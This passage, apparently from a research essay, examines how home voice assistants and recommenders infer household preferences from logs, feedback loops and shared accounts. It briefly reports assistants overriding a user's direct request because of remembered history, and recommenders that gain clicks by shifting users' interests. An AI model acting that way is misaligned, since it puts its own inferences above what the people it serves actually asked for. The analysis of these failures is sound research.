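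The best candidates for preference change in the speaker studies are the boy who missed Google Home and Ella's owner. The boy's want was new, since he could not have missed the device before it arrived. But children miss stuffed rabbits too, and becoming attached to a new object is different from coming to want different friends, stories or music. Ella's owner found it easier to talk to the speaker than to people, according to her mother, but grief alone could explain that.

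The father with the connected house may have acquired a taste for automation from his first device, or he may always have liked gadgets. None of these studies measured what people wanted before they bought a speaker, so the results don't show which is true.

### How the system changes to fit the family

An assistant can adapt to a household through separate profiles, default settings, and the facts and past choices it stores. The company that makes it can also redesign it for every household at once.

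A four-year-old in Milan, Tommaso, asked Google Home for children's stories without naming one, and it played *Rapunzel*. His mother, Petra, explained that it often picked that story because they had often asked for it. If she was right, each new playing may have counted as further evidence that he wanted *Rapunzel*. Mascheroni sees this as an example of speakers narrowing people's choices by repeating what worked before. This reading is plausible but relies on Petra's guess about the software. *Rapunzel* might have been near the top of a popular playlist.

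Defaults can matter just as much. Pamela's Echo played music from Amazon's library, which she found too small, and she believed Google's speaker would have given her everything on YouTube. A screen can show a list of alternatives, but someone who asks a speaker for "some music" generally gets one choice and has to object to it, or think of something better, to hear another.

A company can suddenly undo a family's adaptations by redesigning its assistant. Google withdrew "repeat after me" at the end of 2018, and parents who had relied on it to get their children to eat vegetables had to find another way. Google also introduced Pretty Please, a feature that rewards children with appreciative replies when they say "please" or "thank you". Researchers who visit homes can observe the effects of such decisions, but not how much other families' behavior influenced them.

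Families who never meet can also influence each other, because the habits they form with an assistant can enter its training data. If thousands of children learn to shorten their sentences, a later model might handle short sentences especially well, which would give the next family a reason to use them. No household study could detect this, because the training takes place at the company.

### Mutual domestication on Netflix

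The most complete study of adaptation in both directions is about a video service. For *The Mutual Domestication of Users and Algorithmic Recommendations on Netflix* (2019), Siles, Espinoza-Rojas and colleagues interviewed 25 self-described heavy users in Costa Rica, aged 20 to 53. Each participant showed the researchers their Netflix account and explained what was there and how they chose. The researchers compared these explanations with Netflix's public descriptions of its recommendation system. They argue that users fit the recommendations into their lives while Netflix uses the recommendations to turn users into ideal consumers. They call this mutual domestication and divide it into five dynamics.

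The first is personalisation. Users thought their profiles should reflect who they were and tried to keep them accurate. Lara, 26, was angry when her sister's soap operas changed her recommendations, and told her sister to "stop polluting my profile with things that I do not want". Some people created extra profiles, or used somebody else's account for programmes they weren't sure about. This helps Netflix, since a profile with one user is easier to learn from.

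This also means these viewers were partly controlling the evidence about themselves. When someone watches a doubtful film on a friend's account, the film is missing from their own record and appears in the friend's, even though the friend didn't watch it.

People weighed Netflix's suggestions against other information, such as reviews, social media and what they knew of the cast or director, a practice Siles and colleagues call integration. Catalina, who ran an audiovisual production company, said she followed friends' recommendations far more often than Netflix's. Yet Netflix estimated in 2012 that 75 per cent of viewing came from some sort of recommendation. Both could be true, because Netflix personalises the rows on its home page and the titles in them. If Catalina found a friend's suggestion in one of those rows, she might credit the friend, while Netflix might count the viewing as the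 result of its own recommendation.

Rituals are the habits that tie Netflix to particular times and places. Jimena put on a show over lunch or while ironing, even one she had seen many times, because she wanted company. Monica looked for a film every Saturday that she, her mother and her sister would all like. Netflix records the device, the time of day and the day of the week, and can use them to adjust its suggestions. It could therefore start offering Jimena her old favourites at lunchtime without detecting that she was hardly watching them.

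Resistance covers users' complaints and their attempts to get round the system. Julieta found only telenovelas in Netflix's "Latino" section. Fernando, a gay rights activist, knew there was an LGBTI category but never saw it among his recommendations. Many people resented having a smaller catalogue than Americans, and a few used software that disguised their location, which Netflix tried to block. The only people who had ever cancelled did so because they were short of money. As in the connected houses, people kept using the service even when they were quite dissatisfied with it.

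The fifth dynamic is conversion, in which private viewing becomes something to share with others. María watched one series mainly to talk about it with friends she loved. Netflix twice tried to build friends' recommendations into its service, the second time through Facebook in 2013, but users preferred to discuss programmes elsewhere. By not using the service as intended, they led the company to settle for simple sharing features.

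These dynamics reinforce one another. Adriana, for instance, had put effort into her profile, so bad suggestions annoyed her more because she thought Netflix should have known her by then.

The study is convincing about how users behave but weaker on how Netflix affects them, because it relies on the company's blog posts and public statements for that and didn't measure anyone's tastes before and after. Sofía, a university professor, said Netflix knew her "inside out" because it offered her shows about strong policewomen. Netflix may have discovered that taste, or strengthened it by offering more of the same, and an interview can't show which. The participants were also heavy users, many of whom worked in communications, and they had probably thought about their recommendations more than most people.

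Managing a profile the way Lara did is harder on a speaker. Netflix labels some rows "because you watched" a particular title, so Lara could see that her sister's soap operas were to blame. Petra had to guess why she was hearing *Rapunzel* again.

### From commands to conversation

The German research appeared in 2025, but Habscheid and colleagues ran their project from 2020 to 2023, before Alexa+ existed. No comparable study of families living for months with Alexa+ or another assistant built on a large language model seems to have appeared by December 2026, so any estimate of how much of this applies to them has to rest on how the devices differ.

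The findings about wording should carry over least. A mother in Garg and Sengupta's study said that after her son asked about George Washington, he had to repeat the full name to hear the birthplace again. Google designed the short-term memory in Gemini for Home for follow-up questions like his, and Alexa+ can act on a remark as indirect as "I'm chilly." Families will have less reason to talk in commands. They may still need to adapt their pronunciation because assistants can mishear names, though newer ones may guess better from context.

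Use of newer assistants may also decline less over time. Pamela's family lost interest partly because their Echo misunderstood them, and an assistant that makes suggestions can show people functions they would never have discovered. Amazon's reports of heavier use fit this, but for many customers they cover the first months with a new product, when older speakers were popular too. Heavier use may also not be more varied, because a family that used to make the same few requests might now keep accepting the same few suggestions.

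Routines probably carry over best from older speakers to newer assistants, and they may become harder to reverse. Older speakers could already lock a family into a set of lights and a thermostat. A family has more to rebuild if it stops using an assistant that also keeps the calendar, remembers who is vegetarian and orders the shopping.

It is unclear whether children will become more attached to the new assistants. The older children in the speaker studies lost respect for the device when it gave foolish answers, and the new assistants will give fewer of those. But Alessandro accepted at five that Alexa had no parents, and a better conversation might not have changed his mind.

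Making assistants better at conversation could also introduce a new error. When somebody in the German recordings made a sarcastic remark after a failed request, the device had usually stopped listening, and the remark was meant for the people in the room. An assistant that keeps listening for a follow-up may mistake "Brilliant, thanks" for praise.

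## How an assistant turns behaviour into an estimate of preferences

An assistant can record a person's wishes wrongly in many ways, such as by mistaking sarcasm for praise. Suppose Ellen Marsh is kneading bread and wants to hear Shirley Collins, an English folk singer. Her wish has to pass through several steps before it affects the assistant's estimate of her taste, and each step can distort the record of what she wanted.

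### From a wish to a record

Ellen first has to decide to ask. If Dev is on the phone, or if her last two attempts failed, she may not bother. The log of that afternoon then looks the same as if she had wanted silence.

If she does ask, the assistant has to recognise her words, and it may hear "Phil Collins". In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues at Amazon (2019) give the example of Alexa mishearing "play imagine dragons" as "play maj and dragons" and finding nothing. Some customers give up, some repeat the name more clearly, and some ask for something else, such as "play pop music". That last request is clear and succeeds, so the log contains what looks like good evidence that the customer wanted pop, when they actually wanted one particular band.

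The engineers built a system that learned from customers who rephrased their requests. When it met a request that usually failed, it silently replaced it with a version that had worked for other people. The engineers chose not to have it ask for confirmation because they thought that would annoy customers further. In live tests, its successes outnumbered its failures by almost twelve to one. A later Alexa method also used each customer's own history. In an example from *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (2020), the system corrects "landry room" to "laundry room" because the customer has asked about that room before. The same method could work against Ellen, because a history full of Phil Collins would make the system more likely to interpret her next unclear "Shirley Collins" as a request for him.

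The assistant then chooses what to offer. A speaker generally plays one recording, and some wishes may be easier to meet than others. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) had language models act as householders instructing a home assistant. Some cared most about comfort, and others wanted to keep their devices' running time to a minimum. The assistant satisfied those who prioritised comfort more often, whichever of three models played the householders. Because the householders were simulated, the study can't show how often this happens to real families.

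Suppose an assistant plays a Phil Collins song that Ellen doesn't want while she has dough on her hands. She can say "stop", ask again or let it play. The 2019 Alexa system counted a request as a failure if the customer said "stop", or gave up after Alexa could not find something. It counted everything else as a success, including a song the customer merely tolerated. It also treated two requests as part of one session only if they came within 45 seconds of each other. If Ellen let the song play for two minutes before asking again, the system would have counted her first request as a success.

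The assistant then stores some version of what happened. HomeLLaMA, an experimental home assistant that Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, condenses each conversation into a short profile of the topics, the user's preferences, the command and the plan the user approved. This saves space, but if Ellen rejects two plans and wearily accepts a third, the profile may keep only the third. Assistants also store their own conclusions. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT forms some memories when users ask it to remember something and others by inferring what might be useful later.

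Such inferences can become hard to distinguish from the user's own statements. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated long series of conversations between users and assistants with memory. A model summarised each conversation under instructions to record only what the user had said, but its summaries still included claims that the assistant had introduced and the user had not corrected.

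The assistant updates its estimate from the stored record. The simplest estimate is a proportion, such as how much of the music Ellen has played is folk. More complex methods give extra weight to recent choices or use data from similar customers. Any of these methods can go wrong if several people share the record. When Ellen next asks for "some music", the assistant uses the estimate to choose what to play, and her response becomes new evidence.

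### What a choice depends on

A simple model combines these influences. Let *v* be how much Ellen wants an option and *k* the effort of getting it, both measured on the same scale. She chooses the available option with the highest *v* − *k*.

At first, folk is worth 9 to her and takes 1 unit of effort, while pop is worth 6 and takes none. Subtracting effort from worth gives folk a score of 8 and pop a score of 6, so she chooses folk. A year later the log contains only pop. Her taste may have changed, so that folk is now worth 6 and scores 5. Or folk may still be worth 9, but the assistant mishears the names of folk singers so often that playing folk takes 4 units of effort, which also gives it a score of 5. Or the music service may have dropped her favourite albums, so folk is no longer an option.

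More data of the same kind would not help separate the worth *v* from the effort *k*, because the choices depend only on the difference between them. A thousand evenings of choices would look the same with *v* = 6 and *k* = 1 as with *v* = 9 and *k* = 4.

An option's position in a list can affect choices in the same way as effort. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates users who multiply the value they see in an item by a factor that shrinks as they go down the list. The factor is 1 for first place and about 0.57 for second, so an item worth 0.9 in second place scores about 0.52 and loses to an item worth 0.6 in first place. Anyone who saw only the choice would rank the two items in the wrong order. Chaney and colleagues advise companies to record what their systems recommended alongside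 what people chose, which would let an engineer correct for the order of the list. Circumstances that add effort, such as having dough on one's hands, are much harder to record.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result. It uses the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into actions, including habits, biases and mistakes. For any pattern of behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants, because we can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. The result holds even for an observer who can predict everything the person will do.

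Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Ellen's log fits the theories that she wants exactly what she does at every moment, that she wants nothing and acts mechanically, and that she wants the opposite of whatever she chooses and always blunders. Each of these has a shorter description than the sensible account, in which she loves folk, hates repeating herself and gives up easily when she is busy. This argument is less rigorous than the proof, since how simple a theory looks depends on the language used to describe it.

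People still work out one another's preferences every day. Dev could walk into the kitchen, see the dough and guess that Ellen hadn't chosen Phil Collins, because he assumes a good deal about how people behave. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs such assumptions too. A common one is that people choose what they want most, apart from random slips. This assumption would mislead an assistant about Ellen, because her slips are all towards pop.

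### Half folk, half pop

The error can be large. In an invented example, Ellen wants folk and pop equally often, and her requests in the first month are split evenly between them. Pop requests always succeed, but folk requests succeed only 60 per cent of the time, and each failure ends in pop. Out of every 100 requests, 50 are for folk, of which 30 succeed and 20 end in pop. The log therefore shows 30 per cent folk and 70 per cent pop, as if she preferred pop by more than two to one.

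An engineer who knew the failure rate could correct this by dividing 30 by 0.6 to get 50, the right answer. But suppose Ellen gets discouraged and each month asks for folk only as often as it played the month before.

| Month | Ellen's wish for folk | Requests for folk | Folk in the log | Log corrected for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 18% | 30% |
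| 3 | 50% | 18% | 10.8% | 18% |

The correction still recovers what Ellen asked for, but from the second month her requests no longer match what she wants. Her preference signal has become corrupted, meaning that it no longer supports the assistant's conclusions about what she wants. Better speech recognition would now fix only part of the problem. If every folk request succeeded from the fourth month on, but Ellen went on asking for folk only as often as it had last played, folk's share would stay at 10.8 per cent.

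Dev could produce a log identical to Ellen's through a preference change rather than an expression change. Suppose he is losing interest in folk, so that the share of the time he wants it falls from 50 to 30 to 18 per cent, and he asks for it as often as he wants it.

Real people adjust less mechanically than this. Some of the children in Garg and Sengupta's study kept retrying failed commands to the end, while Pamela's family in Milan asked for less.

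### Feedback loops

Ellen's log affects what she asks for next, and those requests produce the next log. Engineers know such feedback loops best from recommender systems, software that chooses which songs, films or products to show a person based on what people chose before. Companies regularly retrain this software on new choices, many of which it has influenced.

Chaney and colleagues simulated such a loop for 100 users with fixed preferences. When they trained a recommender once, similar users began to choose more of the same items, but the effect soon faded. When they retrained it repeatedly on the choices it had influenced, behaviour became more uniform than it would have been under ideal recommendations, and the users were no better off. In general, the users whose behaviour converged most got the least value from their choices. Because this happened without any change in preferences,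 more uniform behaviour in a log is weak evidence that tastes have converged.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) ran a newer simulation based on purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They simulated two further years with monthly retraining and varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. Each person's consumption became less varied over time at every setting. Even the simulated people who ignored the recommender narrowed their habits, because they still chose mostly from popular items and things they had bought or played before. An engineer who saw a household's choices narrow over two years could easily blame the assistant for something that would have happened anyway.

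### When a loop settles and when it runs away

In the folk example, each month's share of folk is 0.6 times the last, so it falls towards zero. It levels off above zero if some of Ellen's requests still follow her wish. If half of them do, and the other half follow what played the month before, requests for folk go from 50 to 40 to 37 per cent and settle just below 36. The log settles at about 21 per cent, less than half of the true figure.

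Mathematicians call this kind of loop "performative prediction" because the prediction affects the thing it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated retraining settles at a single point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, writes this condition as ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes a little, γ measures how steeply error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how strongly a shift in the data can affect that fit. If the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the settling point by at most εβ/γ. If it fails, the theorem does not guarantee that retraining settles.

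The condition is easier to meet when part of the data doesn't depend on the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data is independent, the factor is multiplied by 1 − α. By the same arithmetic, Ellen's factor falls from 0.6 to 0.3 if half her requests follow her wish. A family's unprompted requests for things the assistant has never suggested therefore help to stabilise the estimate.

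Repeated retraining can settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which retraining settles whenever ε, the strength of the model's effect on the data, is below γ/β. But if ε is between half that limit and the limit itself, retraining settles at the point where the error is highest once that effect is included. So a steady acceptance rate in the Marshes' kitchen would be poor evidence that the assistant had found the right dinners.

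*Performative Prediction* includes an example of a loop that never settles, in which the model keeps alternating between two answers, and something similar could happen in Alexa. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) describes a request that Alexa often misheard as "play theme". Customers rephrased it, and the system learned to replace it with "play team by lorde". The replacement worked, so customers stopped rephrasing. Because the model did not account for its own replacement, "play theme" now looked like a request that succeeded without help, and the system would eventually drop the replacement. The errors would then return, and the cycle would start again.

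Always counting the replacement as part of the customer's request caused the opposite problem. If the system wrongly turned "play la da dee" into "play lady", the failure counted against the original words, which had worked well. The engineers therefore kept customers' words separate from the system's replacements and judged each replacement by its results, which reduced failed requests by up to 31 per cent. This is good evidence that engineers can weaken a feedback loop when they know where the system intervened, though this method doesn't help with a customer who has stopped asking.

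Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends police to districts where officers have found crime before. Officers find crime where they go, so the software can keep sending them to the same district whatever the true crime rates are. Reports from residents weaken this effect but don't remove it, whereas correcting the data for where the police had been lets the software learn the true rates. An assistant that learned only from its own suggestions would have much the same problem, and a family's unprompted requests would correspond to the residents' reports.

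In all these cases, what people want or what the police are looking for can stay fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if recommendations also change people's interests. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item rose or fell slightly depending on whether they clicked on it. They proved that interest in an item that keeps appearing will drift without limit if interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and interest below that level always has a chance of falling further. More accurate recommenders generally sped up the drift, because they kept showing people what they already liked. Showing random items slowed it, and only a steady supply of new items could prevent it.

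The recommender that changed users' interests the most also got the most clicks in the long run, which may help explain why training for satisfaction can reward changing the user. But Jiang and colleagues assumed that exposure is self-reinforcing, and people also get bored. Someone who hears the same song every morning may come to hate it, and the theorem would not apply to an item they are tired of.

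Conversational assistants can add another feedback loop by repeating what they believe about a user back to that user. Kaneko and colleagues gave each of 300 simulated users 24 personal attributes, such as income and household size, and ran 80 conversations for each. With memory switched on, 38 per cent of the assistant's replies brought up something from an earlier conversation. Users often confirmed these details or let them pass, and the details went back into the record. When the researchers removed the assistant's mentions of an attribute, users later disclosed it less often, and the drop was about twice as large as the effect of single replies predicted. Most of what the assistant carried forward was correct, but wrong entries became entrenched if users did not correct them.

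Those attributes are facts about a person, but a preference could spread through a record in the same way. If the assistant says, "Since you like quick dinners, here's a stir-fry," and Ellen responds only to the stir-fry, the assistant may treat her silence about quick dinners as agreement that she likes them.

### Keeping a preference too long

An assistant can also make the opposite mistake, and its memory rules can cause it to keep a preference the user no longer has. In one experiment, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses an instruction to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicts them. The paper describes this as a deliberate imitation of how working memory systems favour keeping entries. People seldom contradict an old preference directly. If Dev mentions that his doctor is worried about his blood pressure, he hasn't contradicted an entry saying that he likes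 salty snacks.

An assistant may override even a direct instruction because of what it has already learned about the user. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) calls this "relational schema lock-in" when the assistant does it without the user's permission. For example, Ellen might ask for one of her mother's slow recipes and get a twenty-minute version because she is usually in a hurry.

Measuring the error is difficult because real conversations don't show when somebody's preferences changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using simulated users. A program first sets what a user prefers and when those preferences change, then a language model writes six months of conversation to match. About 15 per cent of life events, such as a new job or an illness, change between two and five related preferences. The user mentions the event but doesn't announce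 the new preferences.

That rate comes from a study of 160 people, who rated their preferences seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, they also named something new they were about to do and six preferences it might affect. After 17.5 per cent of these events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Large changes within a few weeks are therefore common enough to matter for an assistant that stays for years, although most participants worked in data annotation or AI training and almost all were under 40.

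One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a break-up, she likes to be comforted with stories and images. By December, after a fire at the restaurant and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a "confidence jolt" before a radio debate, the model being tested has to choose among five replies. One gives her three steps for the next day, and another tells the kind of story she used to like.

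The benchmark contains 4,245 such questions about 360 simulated users, and 59 per cent of them concern a preference that has changed. Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent correctly, and ten scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history, which removed those with an obvious answer.

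When they answered wrongly, all 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly, but the average difference was small (29 per cent of wrong answers, against an expected 25). They also averaged 25 per cent on changed preferences and 28 per cent on unchanged ones, so most of their mistakes had little to do with outdated memories in particular. The models had trouble working out what the user wanted from a very long history, whether or not the user's preferences had changed.

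Two newer models often failed to infer a changed preference even when they had the evidence. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5 per cent. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised Astra's score on those conversations from 27 to 49 per cent and Argon's from 58 to 69 per cent. Three annotators who saw the old preference and the conversation about the event did better, with a majority picking the intended new preference for 87 per cent of 60 questions.

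Ordinary memory tools did not solve the problem. Many of them search the history for passages that resemble the current question, but a conversation about a fire doesn't resemble a request for encouragement. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of questions, slightly less often than picking passages at random. The newer models also did worse when they answered from their own notes, even though they had been instructed to write down any preference that had changed.

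*HorizonBench* tests preference changes caused by life events rather than by the assistant, and many of its conversations involve emotional support or storytelling, so its scores don't transfer directly to household choices such as dinners and thermostat settings. It does show that an assistant can retain everything a family has said and still fail to identify what they want now.

Giving recent behaviour more weight would make the estimate better for Dev but worse for Ellen. The corrected log puts the wish for folk at 18 per cent in the third month, and at about 33 per cent on average over all three months. The 18 per cent figure is right for Dev, but Ellen still wants folk half the time. Because their logs are identical, no way of weighting the months can give the right estimate for both. The assistant would need some other kind of evidence, and the simplest way to get it would be to ask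 each of them whether they still like folk.

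## Several people behind one signal

To ask Ellen and Dev separately about folk music, an assistant must know which of them it is talking to and keep a record for each. Many devices have kept one record for the whole home. Some participants in *Strangers in the Room* (2020), a study of how people see smart homes, wanted to avoid spying on their relatives but found this difficult, partly because speakers such as Alexa logged everyone's requests together. Most recommender systems also treat each account as one person, according to *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019).

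A household's combined record may not describe anyone in it. Suppose Ellen gives fish dishes five stars and lamb one, and Dev does the reverse. Fish and lamb both average three, so the record seems to belong to one person who likes them equally. Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, warn that recommendations based on two dissimilar people's ratings may suit neither of them.

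### When school starts

A combined record also depends on how much each person talks to the assistant. In the summer holidays Ellen makes 10 requests a day, Dev makes 2 and Josie makes 28. Kit uses his phone and makes none. Josie makes 70 per cent of the household's 40 daily requests. When school starts, her requests fall to 8 a day and the total falls to 20, so her share drops to 40 per cent.

For simplicity, suppose that all these requests are for music, that Josie asks only for songs from films and that her parents never do. Nobody's taste has changed, but film songs have fallen from 70 to 40 per cent of the combined log in a week, so the household seems to like them less. Ellen's share of the requests has doubled from 25 to 50 per cent, so her folk songs seem twice as popular.

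The estimate is the sum of *s* × *p* over everyone in the house, where *s* is a person's share of all requests and *p* is the proportion of that person's own requests that are for film songs, so a change in either number can move it. If Dev had come to love film songs during the holidays and asked for nothing else, his *p* would have gone from 0 to 1, but the estimate would have risen by only 5 points because he makes one request in twenty. The start of term moved it by 30 points. In this log, the estimate is much more sensitive to Josie's timetable than to her father's tastes, and an assistant that gave extra weight to recent requests would follow the timetable even more closely.

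Josie probably talks to the assistant so much because she has few other ways to play a song. Kit, who has a phone, could love music more than anyone else in the house without the kitchen assistant having any record of it.

### Why perfect records would not be enough

Even if the assistant knew exactly what each person wanted, the household as a whole might have no preferred dinner. Suppose Ellen likes curry best, then pasta, then soup. Dev's order is pasta, soup, curry, and Kit's is soup, curry, pasta. Two of the three prefer curry to pasta, two prefer pasta to soup, and two prefer soup to curry, so every dinner loses to another by two votes to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

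The order in which the assistant presents the options now decides what they eat. If it asks the three of them to choose between curry and pasta, and then between the winner and soup, they will have soup. If it starts with pasta and soup, they will have curry. Either way, it can record that a majority accepted the final suggestion.

Families usually settle questions like dinner by bargaining and giving way to one another rather than by voting. Dev sits through Josie's film on Friday because she let him watch the cricket on Thursday, and Ellen agrees to soup because Kit has had a bad day at school. Both choices are sincere, but Dev hasn't come to like the film and Ellen would still rather have curry.

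### The speaker as referee

*Parenting with Alexa* (Beneteau, Kientz and colleagues, 2020) studied ten families with children over four weeks. None had owned a smart speaker before, according to the project page (*How do families integrate smart speakers and conversational AI into their homes?*), and each received an Amazon Echo Dot. The researchers interviewed the whole family before and after, and recorded parents and children using the speaker at home.

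The researchers found that the device affected family life by fostering communication, disrupting access and helping parents with their existing aims. They attribute all three effects to the device standing in a shared room and responding to anyone who speaks. A small child can use it as easily as an adult can, but anyone within earshot can also interrupt. In *You, Me, and IoT* (Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2022), one surveyed parent described young children who used Alexa to play songs, cancel each other's music and insult one another. If a sister stops her brother's song, the log looks much the same as if he had stopped it because he disliked it.

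Some families also treated the speaker as a neutral third party, Beneteau writes in *Parenting with Alexa While the Family is at Home*, an article for the Joan Ganz Cooney Center. Parents used its timer to settle how long each child could keep a toy, and one child used its random number generator to help decide when an activity would start. Some participants felt that their children listened to Alexa more than to their relatives. Beneteau didn't know whether this would last after the novelty wore off, and four weeks is too short to find out. Beneteau, Guan and colleagues (2020) report in *Assumptions Checked* that the same families used a narrower range of functions as the month went on.

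When two children quarrel over a toy and a parent asks the assistant to set a timer for turns, the request shows that the parent wants the quarrel to end. The assistant can't infer from this that either child wants to hand the toy over, or that a child who obeys the timer likes having one.

Apthorpe and colleagues collected other requests that would mislead an assistant. One woman said that when she tried to talk to her fiancé about their phone use, he would have Alexa play a song so loudly that he couldn't hear her. Judging by the requests alone, he would seem to be keen on music. Another respondent said that an automatic thermostat had ended arguments about the temperature. Nobody in the Marsh house has touched the thermostat since spring, which may mean they are all comfortable or that nobody wants to restart the argument.

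These cases come from 13 interviews and a survey of 508 people in shared American homes. In the survey, 49 per cent said connected devices had improved their relationships at home, 23 per cent said the devices had caused disagreements, and 12 per cent reported disagreements over who should control them. The figures don't measure how often families argue about assistants, because the survey also covered games consoles and smart televisions, and only 43 per cent of respondents had a home assistant or hub. Respondents also answered as individuals, so the survey usually recorded one side of a dispute.

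### The person who installs the system

One respondent's husband fitted smart bulbs, taped over the light switches and had the family control the lights through Alexa. She disliked this because she couldn't turn off the lights silently once the children had fallen asleep. The children disliked it because Alexa sometimes couldn't understand them. The couple argued about it a few times, but his enthusiasm prevailed, "so now I just deal with it", she said. Because several users make requests every day, Alexa's log gives the impression that the whole family likes voice-controlled lighting, even though she and the children dislike it.

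Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call people like the husband, who bring new functions into the smart home, "pilots" and the others "passengers". They concluded from an online survey and one-hour interviews that this division is common in shared homes and affects the habits people form. The homes reflected the pilots' values, which made it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their own lives. The man with the remote control in Morley's study had similar power, but only while he was in the room, whereas a pilot's settings stay in force when the pilot is at work.

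Passengers may also complain to the pilot instead of the system. *User Perceptions and Experiences with Smart Homes* (Schulz, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier interviews with people whose partners had set up a smart home as a hobby. These people dealt with the smart home mainly when it disrupted their routines, and they took their complaints to their partner. The log will contain a correction only if the partner then changes a setting, and that correction will be recorded as the pilot's.

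Schulz and colleagues sent diaries and tasks to 35 people in 16 shared smart homes, each with at least one pilot and one passenger, and found that a person's role influenced how they understood and experienced the home. However, they recruited through a Facebook group for a smart-home company's customers. Participants' floor plans showed between 11 and 57 devices per home, whereas a family with one speaker may have no clear pilot.

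Many people seem to accept that one person will take the lead in introducing a voice assistant. In a survey reported in *Further Exploring Communal Technology Use in Smart Homes* (2020), respondents agreed more strongly that this person should inform the other adults than that this person should consult them.

Technical controls can limit a pilot's power, but households may not want them. For *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019), Zeng and Roesner built an app that could restrict each device by person or location, notify people of what others had done, and let someone without access ask for permission. Seven households in the Seattle area, including couples, flatmates and families with children, used it for a month. Some got on well enough that they didn't need the restrictions. Adding options to suit everybody also made the app harder to use,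 which could put off the less technical people it was partly meant to protect. Zeng and Roesner deliberately studied households without abuse, and people in abusive households can't rely on good manners to protect them.

### Four ways to combine preferences

An assistant that serves several people needs a rule for combining what they want. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the problem as choosing the action *a* that maximizes the sum of *w* × *U*(*a*) across users, within limits such as privacy rules. *U*(*a*) is how well the action serves one person, and *w* is the weight that person gets, which the formula does not determine.

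Unless someone decides how much weight to give each household member's preferences, that weight may depend on how much each person talks. Yang and colleagues explain that developers train language models as if each had one user. The models the researchers tested had no separate slots for several users, so they had to put everyone's labelled requests into a single user's message. They suggest that a model with no rule for settling conflicts may favour whoever speaks most often or most assertively.

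One argument for weighting people's preferences by how many requests they make is that someone who is in the kitchen all day has more at stake in what the assistant plays. But this rule produces the false change of taste in September, and it lets Josie increase her influence by repeating a request. It also penalises anyone the assistant often mishears, because they may give up asking. The number of requests is also a poor measure of importance, since a nut allergy needs mentioning only once and should outweigh a hundred requests for satay.

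Giving each person equal weight solves the September problem. If the assistant averages the tastes of the three people who speak to it, film songs get a third of the total in both seasons. But the assistant then has to estimate everyone's tastes, including those of people who say little. In a week Dev makes 14 requests and Josie makes 196. If each of them wanted film songs half the time, and their requests were independent, random variation would typically make the estimate for Dev wrong by about 13 percentage points and the one for Josie by less than 4. Kit makes no requests, so the assistant has to leave him out or guess his tastes.

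Someone also has to decide whose preferences count, since a nanny may spend more hours in the kitchen than either parent. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in Britain, notes that the people who own and set up smart devices often clash with others in the home who have little say over the settings. Giving everyone's preferences equal weight also works better for some choices than for others. People who want 19 and 21 degrees may both accept 20, but there is no halfway point between two films.

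Deferring to the owner is the easiest rule to apply, and it makes sense for purchases because the owner gets the bill. If Ellen owns the account, the assistant gives film songs no weight in either season, however often Josie asks for them. Applied to everything, this rule treats one person's wishes as the whole household's. A man in Apthorpe and colleagues' survey had a thermostat that started saving energy when his wife's phone left the house, so he had to override it whenever she went out and he stayed in.

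Authority is also less clear in a family than in an office. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models, and in one task the models had to follow a chief executive's instruction over an engineer's when the two conflicted. Leading models frequently failed to keep their priorities stable, even though the researchers had given every user a rank, which Ellen and Dev lack.

A family could instead divide authority by topic, so that Ellen decides on weekday dinners, Dev on the garden and Josie on her bedtime story. Many families already do roughly this. But topics overlap, and dinner affects the budget, Kit's training and what Dev can eat. Somebody may also resent the division. If Ellen plans the meals only because nobody else would, an assistant that sends her every question about food will help keep the job hers. Yang and colleagues leave task-dependent weights to future work.

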